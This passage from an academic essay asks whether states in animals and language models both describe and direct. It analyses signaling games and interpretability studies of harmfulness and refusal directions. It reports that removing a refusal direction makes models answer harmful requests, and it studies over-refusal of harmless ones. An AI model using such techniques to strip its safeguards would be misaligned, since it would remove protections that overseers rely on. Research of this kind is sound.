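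The numbers measure how pleasant it is to imagine each outcome. A hungry person takes the apple, because 5 is more than 1, and a thirsty person takes the water. The −1 counts against taking the apple, whatever the alternatives are, but doesn't produce any particular movement. Counting against an option is a response that suits bad things in general, and it can lead to running, freezing or doing nothing. Carruthers thinks valence also draws attention, because bad things are important to know about, which would explain the onlookers.

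But this reply makes the previous problem worse. Dangerous, disgusting and intrusive things all have negative valence, so valence alone gives a state only the content "bad". To have the content "dangerous", a state must both count against an option and prepare the body for a threat. On Carruthers's picture, that state would be the appraisal, since it causes both the unpleasant feeling and the urge to run.

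### When a directive seems to involve no evaluation

The eyeblink reflex raises a different difficulty. Blinking is useful only when something is about to enter the eye, which would be bad for the eye. The reasoning we applied to the salamander therefore implies that the signal causing the blink presents the approaching object as harmful. Most people would think this attributes too much content to a reflex.

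Barlassina and Khan Hayward suggest further examples: an itch commands scratching and hunger commands eating, but a mild itch or a little hunger may feel neither good nor bad. These cases are weak evidence against the thesis, because they show that a directive state can lack an unpleasant *feeling*, whereas the thesis is about content. A mild itch could represent something as harmful to the skin without being unpleasant.

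One reply to the eyeblink example is that the signal is only a trigger in Ward's sense. If the signal doesn't direct anything, it isn't an example of a directive without an evaluation. But the salamander's signal is probably a trigger too, and then the thesis loses its best illustration.

It may be better to ask whether the animal can weigh the state against anything else. An approaching speck makes a person blink no matter how much she wants to keep her eyes open. A salamander's predator signal might work differently. If a very hungry salamander kept foraging despite a faint predator odor but hid from a strong one, the signal would be doing something like counting against foraging. This isn't far-fetched, since Carruthers thinks that almost all animals capable of learning what is good or bad for them have valence, including snails. Experiments would be needed to find out whether the salamander's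 signal works this way.

### When a response fits several conditions

Artiga's example in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* is a dragonfly. Some of its neurons fire when a small target moves in the right direction, and the dragonfly then flies to intercept the target, succeeding about 95% of the time. If we suppose that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, the firing might represent a mosquito, something nutritious, a small black thing, or a pattern of light on the eye.

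Artiga divides this problem into two. The "horizontal" problem is to choose among the points on the causal path from the mosquito to the neurons. A consumer-based theory can solve it, because the dragonfly's motor system has to catch a mosquito and not a pattern of light. The "vertical" problem is to choose among the properties of the mosquito itself. It was nutritious, small enough to catch and not poisonous, and each property helps explain why catching it was a success. Artiga concludes that the consumer's success doesn't determine which one the neurons represent.

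This is the most serious of the four problems for the thesis. The argument about the salamander handles the horizontal step from odor to predator well, but it doesn't clearly help with the vertical step from predator to danger. Saying that the state represents all the properties at once doesn't help either. Artiga objects that such contents would be far from anything science or common sense attributes to these states. He cites Neander's joke that a theory on which every mental state represents "Today is Tuesday" would also give determinate contents.

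Looking at more varied cases helps a little. If dragonflies eat many kinds of insect, "mosquito" doesn't cover all the successes, but "nutritious" does. Similarly, if a salamander hides from snakes, birds and shrews, the successful cases have in common that something might have eaten it.

The most promising reply is that evaluations come in degrees. Suppose that the salamander's signal is stronger when the risk is greater, and that the salamander then forages correspondingly less. The degree of danger can explain why more caution benefits the salamander on some occasions than on others, but "There is a snake" can't, because it is either true or false. Now suppose that the salamander also weighs the signal against hunger and cold on a single scale. Readings on that scale would all concern how good or bad things are for the animal.

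This is roughly how Carruthers describes valence. He compares it to an approximate sense of number, which lets an animal register that one bush has more berries than another without having the concept of "more". A graded state that an animal can trade off against others therefore has a much better claim to evaluative content than a signal that only triggers a response. But the graded state gets this content from being compared with other states, and a fixed response to one kind of predator involves no comparison.

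### A state that makes an assistant decline

Suppose that a language model used as an assistant has an internal state that makes it decline requests, and that training kept the state because it had this effect. Declining could pick out at least four conditions, and some requests separate them:

| Request | Harmful to answer | Against the developer's rules | Alarming wording | Impossible to answer |
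|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a nerve agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same instructions, disguised as chemistry homework | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How to kill a frozen computer program | No | No | Yes | No |
| Which party to vote for, if the rules forbid such advice | No | Yes | No | No |
| Next week's lottery numbers | No | No | No | Yes |

If every request the model learned to decline had been like the first, its refusals would have fit harm, rules and wording equally well, which is the same problem as in the dragonfly example.

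On a consumer-based theory, the state's content depends on when declining was beneficial. Suppose that people rated the model's replies and that training strengthened whatever led to high ratings. Declining was then beneficial when the raters would have disapproved of an answer. Harm mattered only through its effect on the ratings, whereas the salamander benefits from hiding because the snake itself might eat it. The most plausible content may therefore be "people would disapprove of answering this".

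That would make the state rather like the word "rude". It would still be evaluative in a sense, because it would be about a request's power to produce disapproval. But it would also be accurate about a harmless request that the raters happened to dislike. Harm may be the deeper explanation of why declining was rewarded in the nerve agent case, because the raters may have disapproved of the request for its harm, but it doesn't explain why declining the question about voting was rewarded.

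On a producer-based theory, the state's content depends on which features of requests it has the function of responding to, and these could well be certain topics or words. An imperativist could instead say the content is just "Decline!", with no description of the request.

Finding an active feature for harm inside the model wouldn't show whether the model judges the request harmful, because the feature might instead belong to a story in which somebody gets hurt. Chalmers (2025) describes a similar ambiguity in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be something the system believes, has as a goal, or merely supposes.

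Declining is also not specific to harm, since it suits forbidden and impossible requests too. The case for evaluative content would be stronger if the same state also led the assistant to warn the user or suggest something safer. It would be stronger still if the state made the assistant more reluctant to answer as signs of bad intent increased, while still letting it tell a nurse which dose of a drug is lethal. Such caution is a much better response to harm than to a forbidden topic or an alarming word.

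## Formal models of signals that inform and command

The state that makes an assistant decline links a request to a response, much as the hen's call links food to the chicks' behavior. Philosophers and economists study such links with signaling games, which are models simple enough that one can calculate how closely a signal is tied to the situation that causes it and how closely it is tied to the act that follows. Several philosophers have hoped to use these two measures to separate describing from directing.

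### Lewis's game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games in his book *Convention* (1969). A sender observes the state of the world but can respond only by sending a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and each player's payoff depends on both the state and the act. Lewis's players choose their rules for signaling and acting rationally (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017, *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*). Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so the model also covers creatures that don't choose their signals.

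The simplest game has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Each act suits one state, and the sender and receiver both get 1 if the receiver picks the act that suits the actual state and 0 otherwise. If the sender uses a different signal for each state, and the receiver answers each signal with the right act, they always get 1. If the sender always sends the same signal, or the receiver always does the same act, they average 1/2. The arrangements that always earn 1 are stable because a player who changes rules alone does worse.

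Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, argues that a signal in such an arrangement refers to a state paired with the act that suits it. Nothing in the game makes the signal more about one than the other. The philosopher William Harms, who used game theory to develop Millikan's ideas, calls this "primitive content". It closely resembles the content of a PPR. But every working signal in the simple game has it, so the game can't explain how some signals come to be indicative (descriptive) and others imperative (directive).

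### Who has to deliberate

Lewis proposed to distinguish indicative from imperative signals by asking who has to deliberate. A signal is indicative if the receiver has to work out what to do and the sender does not. It is imperative if the sender has to work out what to do and the receiver just acts. If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral. A doctor who prescribes a treatment without explaining the illness gives an imperative, because the doctor has deliberated for the patient.

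Huttegger applies this criterion to animals. Vervets that hear the leopard call usually run up a tree immediately, so the call looks imperative. When they hear the snake call, they stand on their hind legs, look around, and then have to decide what to do, so this call looks indicative.

California ground squirrels usually give one alarm call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "air" call for a ground predator that is already close and the "ground" call for a distant hawk. Huttegger suggests that one call is an imperative for emergencies and the other an indicative for slower threats. But the calls might only describe the danger as near or far, in which case both would be indicative.

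Huttegger then builds deliberation into the game. Deliberation can be any processing of information that leads to an output, even in a cell, as long as it has consequences such as delay. In one state of the world, the players get a payoff only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once. In the other, they get it only if the receiver deliberates and the sender does not. In evolutionary simulations, every population ended up with one imperative signal and one indicative signal.

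In a more forgiving version of the game, the players get half the payoff if the receiver picks the right act but the wrong player has deliberated. About 80% of populations still reached the ideal arrangement. In the rest, one player always deliberated and the other never did, so all their signals were of the same kind.

These results show that the distinction can arise among creatures without grammar, beliefs or desires. They don't show that it has arisen in any particular species, because the model's payoffs reward the players for dividing the work in this way. Huttegger also treats the distinction as a matter of degree. The smaller the loss in payoff when the wrong player deliberates, the less the distinction matters.

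### Many causes, one act

Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, apply signaling games to signals inside a single organism. On their account, a signal is more imperative when many different states cause it but all call for the same act, and more indicative when one kind of state causes it but the best act varies. Pain can come from a fresh cut, overworked muscles or a healing sprain, which have little in common physically, but in each case the person should protect a part of the body. This supports a graded form of the imperativism about pain that Klein defends.

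To make comparisons like this precise, we need a way to measure how much a signal has to do with states and with acts. Skyrms measures what a signal conveys about a state by how much it changes that state's probability:

change = log₂ (probability of the state given the signal ÷ probability of the state beforehand)

A signal that raises the probability of a state from 1/4 to 1 carries log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of information about that state. The same formula applies to acts. Averaging this quantity over all possible combinations of state and signal gives their mutual information, I(S;M), which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other (M stands for "message"). I(M;A) is the mutual information between the signal and the act.

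### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an assistant receives four kinds of request equally often: violent, fraudulent, incomplete and ordinary. An incomplete request lacks something the assistant needs, such as an attachment. The assistant either answers a request or declines it, where declining means not answering it as asked. Here are three invented signals that might stand between the request and the act:

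- The *label* names the kind of request. The receiver answers ordinary requests and declines two thirds of the others, chosen at random.
- The *switch* is on for violent, fraudulent and incomplete requests and off for ordinary ones. The receiver declines whenever it is on and answers whenever it is off.
- The *noisy switch* is on with probability 0.75 for each of the first three kinds and 0.25 for ordinary requests. The receiver always obeys it.

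For something that happens with probability p, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This gives h(1/2) = 1, h(5/8) = 0.95, h(2/3) = 0.92 and h(3/4) = 0.81. If p is 0 or 1, there is no uncertainty. The two quantities to compare are:

I(S;M) = uncertainty about the signal − average uncertainty about the signal given the request

I(M;A) = uncertainty about the act − average uncertainty about the act given the signal

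The label has four equally likely values, so the uncertainty about it is 2 bits. The request determines the label completely, so I(S;M) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits. The receiver declines 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of all requests, so the uncertainty about the act is 1 bit. In three cases out of four, someone who knows the label still has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the act. The average remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so I(M;A) = 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits.

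The switch is on for 3/4 of requests, so the uncertainty about it is 0.81 bits. The request determines the switch and the switch determines the act, so both quantities are 0.81 − 0 = 0.81 bits.

The noisy switch is on for (3/4 × 3/4) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 5/8 of requests, so the uncertainty about it is 0.95 bits. Someone who knows the request still has an uncertainty of 0.81 bits, so I(S;M) = 0.95 − 0.81 = 0.14 bits. The act always follows the signal, so I(M;A) = 0.95 − 0 = 0.95 bits.

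| Signal | I(S;M), in bits | I(M;A), in bits | Larger quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 2 | 0.31 | Information about the request |
| Switch | 0.81 | 0.81 | Neither |
| Noisy switch | 0.14 | 0.95 | Information about the act |

Martínez and Barlassina proposed a test for valence that compares information about the world with information about behavior. If we measure both as mutual information, the label counts as descriptive, the switch as a pushmi-pullyu representation (PPR), and the noisy switch as directive.

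The result for the noisy switch is suspicious because the noisy switch does the same job as the switch, only less accurately. When a receiver always obeys a signal and has a different act for each of the signal's values, I(M;A) equals the whole uncertainty about the signal, and I(S;M) equals that amount minus the sender's randomness. The noisy switch therefore counts as directive only because its sender makes mistakes. In the same way, the eagle call of Papineau's vervets could change from a description into a command because the vervets became worse at spotting eagles.

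The numbers also depend on which states we list. Suppose the noisy switch responds to alarming words rather than switching at random, and these words appear in three quarters of the violent, fraudulent and incomplete requests and a quarter of the ordinary ones. If we count wording as part of the state, I(S;M) rises to 0.95, and the noisy switch counts as a PPR although nothing inside the assistant has changed.

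The switch raises a different problem. Someone who knows it is on knows exactly what the receiver will do, but not which of three requests has arrived, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If a signal with many causes and one appropriate act is imperative, the switch seems more imperative than indicative, yet its two mutual informations are equal. We could avoid this problem by treating the three kinds of request as a single state, "unsuitable to answer", but we would need a reason to group them. Mower's experiment on warmth raised the same issue.

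### Function, error and value

Mutual information doesn't depend on whether a signal is useful. Suppose someone rewires the receiver so that it answers when the switch is on and declines when it is off. The assistant now helps with every violent and fraudulent request and refuses every ordinary one, but both quantities are still 0.81. Shea and colleagues make the same point about a receiver that always chooses the worst possible act.

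They therefore distinguish informational content from functional content. A signal has functional content only if some selection process maintains the way the players use it. Its functional content is the state or states in which the receiver's response makes both players better off than they would be without signals. This closely resembles Papineau's rule, and it allows for error.

In one of their examples, adapted from work on animal displays, a female's payoff is 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality male and 1 for refusing. All high-quality males and a third of low-quality males give a costly display, and females accept half of the males that display. These strategies can be stable. Half of the displaying males are low-quality, so the display doesn't rule out either kind. But accepting is better for the female than refusing only if the male is high-quality,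 so the functional content of the display is "high quality", and a low-quality male's display is false.

The information a signal carries isn't enough to justify calling it false. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who wears glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. At first the person reaches left for things on the right. We would naturally say that the visual system misrepresents where things are, although it carries as much information about their locations as before.

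Functional content handles function and error much better, but it doesn't settle whether a content is evaluative. If the incomplete requests in the example were replaced with cruel ones, the switch would be on only for harmful requests, whereas before it was also on for some that merely lacked an attachment. "Harmful" would then fit the switch much better, yet every number in the table would stay the same. Adding payoffs doesn't solve the problem, because they only help to select a content from the states the modeler has listed. If the list contains "violent" but not "harmful", the content will be "violent".

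Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, raises the related problem of what makes a representation an instruction to perform an act rather than a description of that act as having a certain value. The switch might make the assistant decline directly, or it might raise a score for declining, which a later mechanism compares with the score for answering. If nothing else affects the scores, the two designs behave identically and give the same mutual information. They differ only when there is a competing reason to answer, such as an emergency, which could outweigh the score for declining but not override a simple instruction. Butlin argues that the more liberal view of directive content, which may seem the default, has weaker support than it first appears, and that a stricter view has much in its favor.

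### Tight coupling and flexibility

The popular view that tight coupling to behavior makes a signal directive comes largely from this tradition, and it seems to conflict with Ward's demand for flexibility. Ward finds the view in Lewis, Huttegger, Martínez and Klein, and Butlin, and in Kevin Zollman's 2011 paper on separating directives from assertions.

Mutual information can't distinguish directives from Ward's triggers. If a muscle contracted whenever its motoneuron fired, and never otherwise, the mutual information between the two would be as high as possible, but the firing would still be a trigger.

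Much of the conflict disappears if, as Ward suggests, outcomes are coupled to the signal while behaviors vary. For example, a flashing yellow traffic light directs drivers to be cautious, which they can do by slowing down, listening for other cars or holding a foot over the brake.

The switch could work like this too. Suppose that when it is on, the assistant refuses outright, asks for whatever is missing or offers a safer alternative, each a third of the time. Knowing that the switch is on then makes it certain that the assistant will decline but leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty about how. If the assistant does none of these things when the switch is off, I(M;A) is 0.81 bits whether A stands for the outcome or for the behavior. Mutual information is therefore compatible with the flexibility Ward requires but doesn't measure it, since an assistant that always recited the same refusal would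 also get 0.81 bits.

Lewis's criterion, which tends to count a signal as indicative if the receiver deliberates, seems wrong when the receiver deliberates only about means. If the assistant examines each request to decide how to decline it, it is deliberating, so the signal starts to look indicative. But a person told to get the last ingredient for dinner has been given an instruction, even if they must decide between the grocery store, a neighbor and the garden. A better criterion would consider what the receiver deliberates about. A signal directs if it settles the outcome and the receiver works out only the means, but it may only inform if it leaves the outcome open.

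Ward notes that her condition resembles a requirement for the consumers of representations that Butlin considered in 2020 and eventually rejected. Still, her condition suggests a useful experiment in which researchers hold a signal fixed, change the circumstances, and see whether the outcome stays the same while the behavior changes.

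## Experiments on judging harm and refusing

In June 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported what looked like a single state in language models that both described a request as harmful and directed the model to refuse it. They used difference of means to find a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in the models' activations at the end of the prompt. When they added this direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse them. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that when the removal test was replicated, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and the model still answered every harmless one.

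So a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests was enough to produce refusal and mostly necessary for it. The hen's call is similar, since it varies with the food and brings the chicks to it. On this evidence, one could have called the direction a PPR that describes a request as harmful and directs the model to refuse it.

The model refuses most of the harmful requests in such sets and answers most of the harmless ones, so the difference between averages that the researchers used to find the direction may reflect harm, the coming refusal, or both. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an extreme case. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, a "harm" direction and a "refusal" direction computed from overlapping sets of requests had a cosine similarity of 0.977, where 1 means the same direction. Reblitz-Richardson regards this as close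 to a tautology. To find out whether a model has separate states for harm and refusal, experimenters need harmful requests that it answers or harmless requests that it refuses.

### Harmful but answered, harmless but refused

Chat models mistakenly answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these mistakes to separate the harmfulness of a request from the model's refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

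They recorded activations at two positions. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few standard tokens after the request to mark where the model's reply begins. At each position they located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to, as Zhao and colleagues explain on the project's website:

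| Request | Nearer cluster at the end of the request | Nearer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers it | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses it | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of a request, the model's activations group by whether the request is harmful, regardless of whether the model goes on to refuse, but a few tokens later they group by whether it is about to refuse. A model can therefore refuse a harmless request even when its activations at the end of the request group that request with other harmless ones.

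Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal and tested it on harmful requests phrased persuasively enough to get past Qwen2's training. The detector caught 75% of them, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, caught 17.8%. Researchers can therefore use the signal to detect harmful requests, but this doesn't yet show that the model itself uses it for anything except refusing.

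The clusters alone can't rule out another interpretation of the second column, which Zhao and colleagues raise in a post also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Perhaps the activations at the end of the prompt still sort by harm, but the model misjudged these requests. If the model mistook a harmless request for a harmful one, it would refuse for that reason, and its activations would cluster with those of harmful requests.

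The pattern may also not be general. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that harmless requests a model wrongly refused overlapped with requests it didn't refuse. That fits Zhao and colleagues' findings at the end of the request, but not at the end of the prompt. The layer also matters. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are closely aligned at middle depth and nearly perpendicular only in late layers.

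Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In their slides, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. But adding either one to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so an experimenter who looked only at refusals could not tell them apart.

### Asking the model about harm

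To distinguish them, Zhao and colleagues changed the question. They described what the user wanted, such as making a cake, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. The model normally answered "No" for the cake. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction produces refusals without changing that judgment.

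The design supports the first half of this conclusion well. A compliant assistant says "Certainly" when it starts to help. If the harmfulness direction simply pushed the model toward refusing, the word should have become less likely, but it became more likely.

The second half is weaker, because "No" is a typical refusing word. If the refusal direction makes all such words more likely, it would keep the answer at "No" even if it also made the cake seem harmful. The unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that the model's judgment stayed the same.

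The slides include a case that bears directly on this problem. For a request to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". Here is what different hypotheses about the refusal direction predict for the two requests:

| What adding the refusal direction does | Cake | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Affects neither the judgment nor the choice of words | No | Certainly |
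| Makes requests seem harmful, without favoring "No" | Certainly | Certainly |
| Strongly favors "No", whatever happens to the judgment | No | No |
| Makes requests seem harmless | No | No |
| *Observed* | *No* | *No* |

The result rules out the second hypothesis, so the refusal direction isn't just another harmfulness direction. The fourth hypothesis is hard to believe because the direction also makes the model refuse requests for cake recipes. That leaves the third, which restates the worry about "No". Under this hypothesis, the model's judgment could stay the same, or it could change while a stronger push toward one word hides the change.

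A fairer experiment would use answers with no connection to refusing. The model could reply "A" or "B", with the meanings of the letters swapped on half the trials, or rate the harm from 1 to 10. If adding the refusal direction didn't change these answers, we could conclude that it hadn't changed the model's judgment of harm.

The evidence for the better-supported half also varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson repeated this kind of test on newer models, and adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies and, at first, 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But in a stricter version, which matched the size of the push and compared it with a push in a random direction, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies and moved them slightly toward "safe". The support for the causal claim therefore comes from the Qwen models and the models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

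### From harm to refusal

If judging harm and refusing are separate, something has to connect them, and whether either is a pushmi-pullyu representation (PPR) depends partly on how it does. The hen's call, which is a PPR, leads directly to the chicks' response, whereas a belief contributes to a response only in combination with other things.

Reblitz-Richardson studied the connection in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, by swapping activations between 42 pairs of matched requests on which moral judgment went opposite ways. Swapping everything that the relevant parts of the model write just before the reply shifts both the model's moral judgment and its tendency to refuse. The question was how much of each shift survives if the swap includes only some directions that carry moral content. As the number of directions grew from 1 to 3, 8 and 16, the share of the full effect changed as follows:

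| Directions swapped | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Swapping a single harm direction gave 33% of the effect on refusal, which was about the most that the moral directions contributed to refusal. The model's moral judgment drew on much more than that one direction. OLMo-3 therefore appears to have information about right and wrong that affects its moral judgments but has little effect on whether it refuses. The sample is small, and Reblitz-Richardson's interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero.

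Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently. In a middle layer, swapping moral content gave 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so refusal there seems to use roughly what judgment uses. The result for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between and was inconclusive. Together, these results don't support a single account of how language models get from harm to refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They computed a harm direction for each of six languages from matched pairs of malicious and harmless requests. In a middle layer, the English direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the others. A probe for the language of a request was right 40% of the time in that layer, compared with 99.6% in an early layer and 17% by chance. A direction this similar across languages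 can't be tracking particular alarming words, and because the requests came in matched pairs, it probably isn't just tracking dangerous topics.

When Sarvam-30B refuses, its activations change in a direction almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer. Kompella and Mahajan nonetheless found that adding the harm direction at every step while the model was writing made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. When they added the harm direction during only a single pass through the network, its effect on the likelihood of a refusing word faded within a few layers and was gone by the output.

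The 4% is interesting because an instruction to refuse should work on harmless requests too. In this model, the harm direction seems to act more like evidence, leading to refusal only if the rest of the request also suggests harm. Alternatively, the harmful requests may already have been close to some threshold, so that an equal push took them over it. In either case, a later step determines whether the model refuses, and the harm direction is one of its inputs.

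A reasoning model can carry out part of that process in words. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, writes out its reasoning before it replies. When Reblitz-Richardson began this reasoning with an analysis critical of a harmless request, the model refused in all seven cases. Seven cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that this model can arrive at a refusal by something like inference, which PPRs were supposed to make unnecessary.

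In the same experiments, Kompella and Mahajan computed a direction by comparing refused requests with answered ones. It separated the two cleanly, but adding it made Sarvam-30B refuse at most one of five requests. Five trials are few, but a direction can evidently distinguish refused requests from answered ones without causing refusal. A direction is a candidate for directing refusal only if adding it causes the model to refuse.

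### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Besides refusing harmful requests, assistants also decline when a request is incomplete, when nobody could know the answer, or when someone asks about the assistant's childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used four existing data sets to collect eleven kinds of requests that assistants decline. These include requests for help with crimes, hateful content, professional advice the model isn't qualified to give, tasks it can't perform, and harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. For each kind, they computed a direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B-Chat, using 32 requests of that kind and 32 that the model should answer.

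In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy were the most similar, and those for incomplete or impossible requests formed another group. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal correspond to different directions. This agrees with an earlier paper, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025), which found several independent directions, and cones of directions, that mediate refusal.

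Similarities of about 0.5, which might also suggest that the directions have a common part, can arise without one because Joad and colleagues subtracted the average for the same harmless requests when computing most of the directions. That average and the averages for two kinds of refused request form the corners of a triangle. If the corners are equally far apart, the two directions from the harmless corner meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. This would be true even if the two kinds of refused request had nothing in common except being different from the harmless ones.

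In a steering experiment, Joad and colleagues added each direction while a model processed 200 test requests, half of which it should decline. They chose the requests so that the unsteered model got exactly half of each group right. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage the steered model declined of the requests it should decline, and the second is the percentage it declined of the requests it should answer. Without steering, every cell would be 50 / 50.

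| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Tasks the model can't perform | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

With few exceptions, the directions had nearly the same effect, making the model decline almost every request, whether it should or not. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had less effect in Llama 3 and almost none in Qwen.

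The similarity is less surprising than it looks, because Joad and colleagues chose steering strengths at which the models refused at least 90% of harmful requests, and nearly any two effective directions will look alike when their refusal rates are both close to 100%. In their results for weaker steering, however, refusals of harmful and harmless requests still rose together for every direction, though somewhat more slowly for those unrelated to safety.

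Removing directions showed more of a difference between kinds of refusal. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models rarely gave safety refusals, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported, or that treated the models as human. Those refusals must therefore depend partly on something else. Removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds together reduced refusals of every kind.

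The steered models also declined in different ways depending on the direction used. Steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as human led it to point out that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The directions for unanswerable and unsupported requests produced statements that something was impossible, and others produced moral judgments, professional disclaimers or legal warnings.

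Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an activation down into a few features from a large set, to explain why such different directions have such similar effects. They looked for features that were active more often when a model correctly refused a request than when it correctly answered one. A few of these features appeared in many kinds of refusal. A larger number appeared in only one or a few kinds and matched particular styles, such as a legal disclaimer. Steering with the average of ten refusal features also made the model refuse both good and bad requests more often, while random sets of ten features had much weaker effects. This is better evidence that the directions share a part than the cosines were, because it doesn't depend on subtracting the same harmless average.

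Some of the core features are hard to interpret. When Joad and colleagues had a language model label them, several got a label about harm in one data set and about the assistant's abilities in another. Since the features came from the token just before the reply, they may reflect the coming refusal more than the request. Joad and colleagues also say that they used these interventions to test whether directions are relevant to refusal, not to establish that refusal happens through them.

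### Is either direction a pushmi-pullyu representation?

It's now possible to apply the four tests for membership to the harmfulness and refusal directions.

The harmfulness direction does well on the first criterion, which requires a condition on which success depends. Answering "Certainly" to the question about harm is right only if the request could cause harm, and refusing is usually right only under the same condition. The direction's different uses therefore depend on harm, much as the uses of a belief about an umbrella's location depend on where the umbrella is. The evidence from six languages makes it unlikely that the direction instead represents "contains alarming words". A more plausible alternative is that it represents a particular kind of harm, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do.

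The harmfulness direction fails the test for separate components. When asked whether a request is harmful, the model can use the direction to answer without refusing. It can also comply with a request that the direction still marks as harmful. On Bauer's account, the harm judgment is therefore available as a separate premise, so the direction is not a pushmi-pullyu representation (PPR).

The harmfulness direction works as a description. The prompt sets the goal by asking for a yes-or-no answer on one occasion and for instructions on the other, and the same information about harm bears on both. A defender of PPRs might say that the direction is of Danón's flexible variety, with refusal as one response and "Certainly" as another, but the direction doesn't supply the goal in either case. The mistakes that Zhao and colleagues collected also count against treating the harm and refusal states together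 as one PPR, because each state can occur without the other, so at best the two form a conjunction.

The refusal direction could still be a PPR by itself. A hen's food call both describes food and directs the chick to come, even if the chick can see the grain for itself. Similarly, a model's refusal state could describe something even if the model has a separate state for harm.

According to consumer-based teleosemantics, the refusal direction would describe the condition under which refusing is beneficial. For the common core that Joad and colleagues found, that condition can't be harm, since the same features are active when the model declines incomplete and impossible requests. Something like "unsuitable to answer as asked" fits better, which is close to the condition that seemed to fit the invented switch for four kinds of request. A direction computed only from harmful requests may have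 a narrower content, but if its effect comes mostly from the core, it isn't clear that the narrower part contributes to refusal.

The test about components gives different results in different models. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the accuracy of its moral judgments fell only from 75% to 73%. Nothing except refusing seems to depend on the direction, so it passes the test, though a motoneuron would pass for the same reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions made almost no difference, so judgment and refusal appear to share something in that model. The case that the refusal direction describes is therefore stronger in Llama than in OLMo-3, but the case that it is undivided is weaker, because Llama seems to use what the direction carries when it is judging and not refusing.

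Joad and colleagues got a range of refusal styles by adding eleven different directions. Eleven triggers with a stock phrase each would also produce such a range, so the result does not establish the flexibility that Ward requires of a directive representation, which is that *one* state could bring about the same outcome through different behaviors.

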